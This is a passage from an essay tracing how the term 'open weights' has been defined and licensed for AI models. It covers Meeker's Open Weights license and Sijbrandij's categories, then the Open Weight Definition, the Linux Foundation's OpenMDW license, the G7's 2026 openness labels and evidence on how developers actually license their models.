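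### Responses to Meeker

Sijbrandij worked out five categories of license with Meeker's input:

- Proprietary: nobody can use the material without the owner's permission.
- Collaborator: approved partners can use it for non-commercial work under a non-disclosure agreement.
- Available: anyone can download and use it, but not commercially.
- Ethical: anyone can use it, even commercially, except for purposes the license forbids.
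- Open: the license meets all ten of OSI's criteria.

A developer can put each part of a release in a different category. If a lab publishes its code under the MIT License but forbids commercial use of the weights, it has released open source code and "Available Weights." Sijbrandij reserved the name "Open Weights" for the last category so that a company would know it could build a product on the model.

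His test differs slightly from Meeker's. She wanted to preserve Freedom Zero and the rules against discrimination, while he asked for the whole Open Source Definition "as it applies to weights." One of OSI's ten rules requires source code, and he didn't explain what should take its place.

Fanelli (2023), in *LLaMA2 isn't "Open Source"*, mentioned Meeker's definition but saw "still no community consensus." He reported that most AI engineers already used "open source" to mean only that the weights could be downloaded. He was content for people to use "open source" and "open weights" interchangeably. He mainly cared that companies kept releasing models, and Meta had just given away about $2 million worth of computing.

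Fanelli distinguished open weights from restricted ones much as Meeker did. He called StableLM's weights open, because they had an Apache 2.0 license, and Llama 2's weights "restricted." He also had a category for "contaminated" weights, such as those of Dolly 1.0, whose training data came with terms that barred commercial use. A company could download Dolly 1.0 freely but not put it in a product. Meeker's definition doesn't cover this problem, because it leaves out rights in training data.

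FranklinGraves asked on the project's discussion page, in a post titled *What's the IP for NNWs?*, which intellectual property rights, if any, cover neural net weights (NNWs). Graves doubted that copyright does, and argued that publishing a model destroys any trade secret in it. Graves also wondered why a project about weights had a license that extended to software and data, when developers already had suitable licenses for both. The post has no replies.

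The Open Source Initiative credits Meeker with having "formalized many of these conversations" about sharing weights. It still treats open weights as a compromise, adequate for some low-stakes uses but not for health care or self-driving cars.

### OSS Capital's promise to sponsor OSI

In the launch post, Meeker wrote that OSS Capital had committed to sponsor OSI's work on a definition and that she hoped the two efforts would "dovetail." On June 21, 2023, less than two weeks after the launch, representatives of the firm met in San Francisco with OSI board members and people from Mozilla, Creative Commons and other groups to set the terms for a first working document. In September, the Open Source Initiative (2023) named OSS Capital as the platinum sponsor of a webinar series on defining open source AI.

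The two efforts were not very compatible. OSS Capital had helped pay for a process that ended up excluding the weights-only releases that Meeker's definition allows.

### The Open Weight Definition

In January 2025 the Open Source Alliance published a draft standard with almost the same name as Meeker's. OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* starts from OSI's Open Source Definition and changes "as little as possible." Most of its ten criteria apply OSI's software rules to weights. In *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?*, Belshaw reproduces the criteria and suggests they may be a better guide to openness than OSI's definition for AI.

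The alliance replaced the rule on source code with a requirement that developers supply the weights in the form a practitioner would use. Deliberately scrambled weights and checkpoints saved partway through training don't count. Developers may offer compressed versions only if they clearly distinguish them from the original. Meeker's project has no comparable rule, so a company could release a half-trained checkpoint under the project's license, keep the finished model private and advertise the release as Open Weights.

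According to Bridgwater (2025), in *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity*, the draft protects the freedoms to use and share a model, but not necessarily to study or modify it. Meeker's project divided the four freedoms the same way in 2023, but for a different reason. Its README describes weights as a new kind of thing that the idea of source code doesn't fit. Sam Johnston, who convened the alliance, told Bridgwater that "for AI, the data is the source." In Johnston's view, an open-weight release lacks data that the developer could in principle have supplied, and the label lets users know it is missing.

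The alliance's README discusses the views of Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, but doesn't mention Meeker. The drafters were adapting OSI's rules, so they could easily have reached a similar standard without her.

Bridgwater also quotes Amanda Brock, the chief executive of OpenUK, who thought it was a mistake to try to define "open source AI" as a whole. She wanted separate definitions of openness for data, weights and other components, which is close to what Sijbrandij had proposed in 2023. She also thought a developer who couldn't legally share some of the data should call the result partially open.

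### The OpenMDW license

In May 2025, the Linux Foundation, which supports many large open source projects, introduced OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights), a license for AI models. According to its *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025), experts at Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft contributed to the license. Of all the later work, OpenMDW is the closest to Meeker's license, because both are permissive and neither restricts what people use a model for.

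Both licenses can also cover much more than weights. ScanCode LicenseDB's *OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.0* covers a model's architecture and parameters together with related data, documentation and software. Neither license requires a developer to release any of the extra material. The foundation covers it because choosing separate licenses for the code, documentation and data is a lot to ask of developers who aren't lawyers, which also answers Graves's question about scope.

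The main difference concerns patents. White (2025) explains in *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* that anyone who starts a patent lawsuit over the licensed material loses the OpenMDW license. A company that built a product on a model and then sued the model's developer for infringing one of its patents would lose its right to use the model. The Open Weights license has no such clause, so the company could keep selling the product while it sued. This matters most to businesses that worry about patent claims, such as those that helped write OpenMDW.

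OpenMDW also names database rights, which protect collections of data in some countries, and frees a model's output from any license terms. The Open-Weights license mentions neither, though its broad grant may have much the same effect in practice.

White calls OpenMDW "the first truly permissive license designed from the ground up" for machine learning models. That may be wrong. Meeker's launch post promised a license two years earlier, though the text her project eventually published is undated. Neither White nor the foundation's account of why it wrote the license mentions her.

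Companies have begun to use OpenMDW. The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 on May 28, 2026 and announced that NVIDIA would adopt it for future models in four families, including Nemotron. Arcee AI, a model developer, switched its Trinity models, including those already released, from Apache 2.0 to OpenMDW-1.1. The company explained in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* that Apache 2.0 covers code well but "was never written to speak to weights." Meeker's project had made a similar argument about open source licensing in general. *For Approval*, a request for OSI to approve version 1.1, lists models from ByteDance and IBM among those released under the first version.

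### The G7's labels

On May 29, 2026, the G7's digital ministers approved a non-binding document that sets out four labels for describing the openness of AI. The top two, "Open Source AI with Open Data" and "Open Source AI," both require training code. The first also requires all the training data, while the second accepts a detailed description of any data that the developer can't share for legal or technical reasons.

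The third label, "Open Weights AI," requires only the weights and the code to run them, under an open source license. If the license restricts commercial use, certain purposes or certain countries, the model gets the fourth label, "Weights Available AI." A model under OpenRAIL-M, one of the responsible-AI licenses, would get this fourth label because of its restrictions.

The ministers separated the last two labels by Meeker's criterion, whether the license allows any use. They ask for slightly more than her project does, because a developer must also release the code that runs the model. They also combined Sijbrandij's "available" and "ethical" categories in the fourth label, so a user has to read the license to find out whether it bans all commercial use or only a few harmful purposes.

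The G7 document doesn't mention Meeker. The Open Source Initiative (2026) helped draft it over three months and knew about her definition, so her ideas could have reached the ministers through OSI. There is no evidence that they did, and OSI, given its background, hardly needed Meeker to suggest that a license with use restrictions isn't open. OSI had long warned that weights alone were not enough, but it helped governments write a label for models released with little more than their weights.

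In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), the analyst firm RedMonk applied the labels to 68 prominent models. Twenty-eight were closed. Of the other 40, half were Open Weights AI and half were Weights Available AI, so none qualified for either open source label. RedMonk left out the fully open Olmo and Pythia models because they weren't particularly competitive with the rest.

RedMonk concluded that the G7 had in effect replaced "open source AI" with "open weights," since no major competitive model could meet the stricter standard. It thought this could be the best possible outcome if "open source" went back to describing source code. Sijbrandij had made a similar argument in 2023, when he objected to calling weights open source. But RedMonk wasn't sure that even the G7 could persuade the industry to adopt its terms.

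### Has anyone used Meeker's license?

There is little evidence that developers have used the Open Weights license. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of license texts, has an entry for it, and Wind River, the software company behind the *Open Weights Permissive License*, also keeps a copy. These listings help people identify the license but don't show that anyone has applied it to a model. No well-known model appears to use it. The Open-Weights repository has never published a formal release.

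In 2025 a researcher who publishes as gabtos worked with OSI to examine about 20,000 models on Hugging Face with "open" in their names or metadata. Apache 2.0 was the most common license, at 23% of the sample, followed by MIT at 5%. Another 58% had no known license. Meeker's license wasn't among the ten most common, the tenth of which covered only 82 models. Developers might still have used it for a few of the 814 models whose license was recorded only as "other."

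This sample is unusual because it came from a search for the word "open", but McDuff and colleagues had also found a license on fewer than half of the models in their much larger count. According to the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, users of unlicensed models can't easily tell what they may do with them. A better standard license wouldn't help much here, because these developers haven't attached any license.

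Large developers have had little reason to choose Meeker's license either. The same researcher found that they generally used custom licenses with restrictions for their largest models and standard open source licenses for smaller or older ones. Companies that want restrictions can't use the Open Weights license, and the others can use Apache 2.0 or MIT, which their customers' lawyers already know. OpenMDW faces the same competition, but the Linux Foundation and several of the largest technology companies have promoted it.

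### What "open weights" means now

Many people now call any model they can download open-weight. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define open-weight models as those "whose parameters are publicly available for download," and give Meta's Llama 4 as an example. They acknowledge that Llama licenses are restrictive, and for that reason don't call the models open source, but they still call them open-weight. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which tracks the use of AI models in science, likewise classifies a model as open-weight if people can download it or run it locally, whatever its license.

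This usage makes sense for people who study risk, because the main dangers of releasing weights are the same under any license. Özcan and colleagues argue that access to the weights is a more pressing concern for governments than the license, because developers often can't enforce license terms.

But the license can determine whether a business may use the model at all. Under Meta's terms for Llama 4, as gabtos quotes them, people and companies based in the European Union get no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A startup in Lyon might be able to download one of these "open-weight" models but have no permission to use it. In *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley tells companies that the license is often the first legal issue to examine, since developers increasingly write their own and add obligations well beyond giving credit. In TechTarget's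 *A legal minefield*, Richard Fontana of Red Hat warns that unfamiliar and badly drafted licenses create a legal risk that real open source licenses don't.

The table compares four ways of labeling a model whose developer has released the weights and inference code, but no training code or data.

| License terms | Sijbrandij | OpenWeight | G7 | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use allowed, under an open source license | Open Weights | Open Weight | Open Weights AI | Open-weight |
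| Some harmful uses forbidden | Ethical Weights | Doesn't qualify | Weights Available AI | Open-weight |
| Commercial use forbidden | Available Weights | Doesn't qualify | Weights Available AI | Open-weight |

Some researchers use "open-weight" in a sense close to Meeker's. McDuff and colleagues apply it only to models without "restrictions of any kind," such as those under the MIT License.

Industry uses the term "open weights" more loosely. On July 24, 2026, more than 230 companies and other organizations, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The letter describes open weight models as those "that anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure." It sets no licensing standard, although "anyone" and "modify"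 might suggest a generous license.

The letter also defends distillation, in which a developer uses one model's output to train another. Meta signed the letter even though its Llama 2 license had restricted distillation. Signatories could support open weights and still disagree about what a license should allow.

In her 2026 interview with Stanford Law School, Meeker welcomed the letter. She said it was the first time she had heard so many people "get behind this idea," although she and others had been discussing it two or three years earlier. But she thought people who talk about open weights are often unclear about what they mean. Some mean that users can do whatever they want with the weights, as under an open source license, but she said many people use the term to mean "just free of charge."

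Meeker didn't mention her own definition in the interview. Her phrase "open weights models under open source licenses" would be nearly redundant under that definition.
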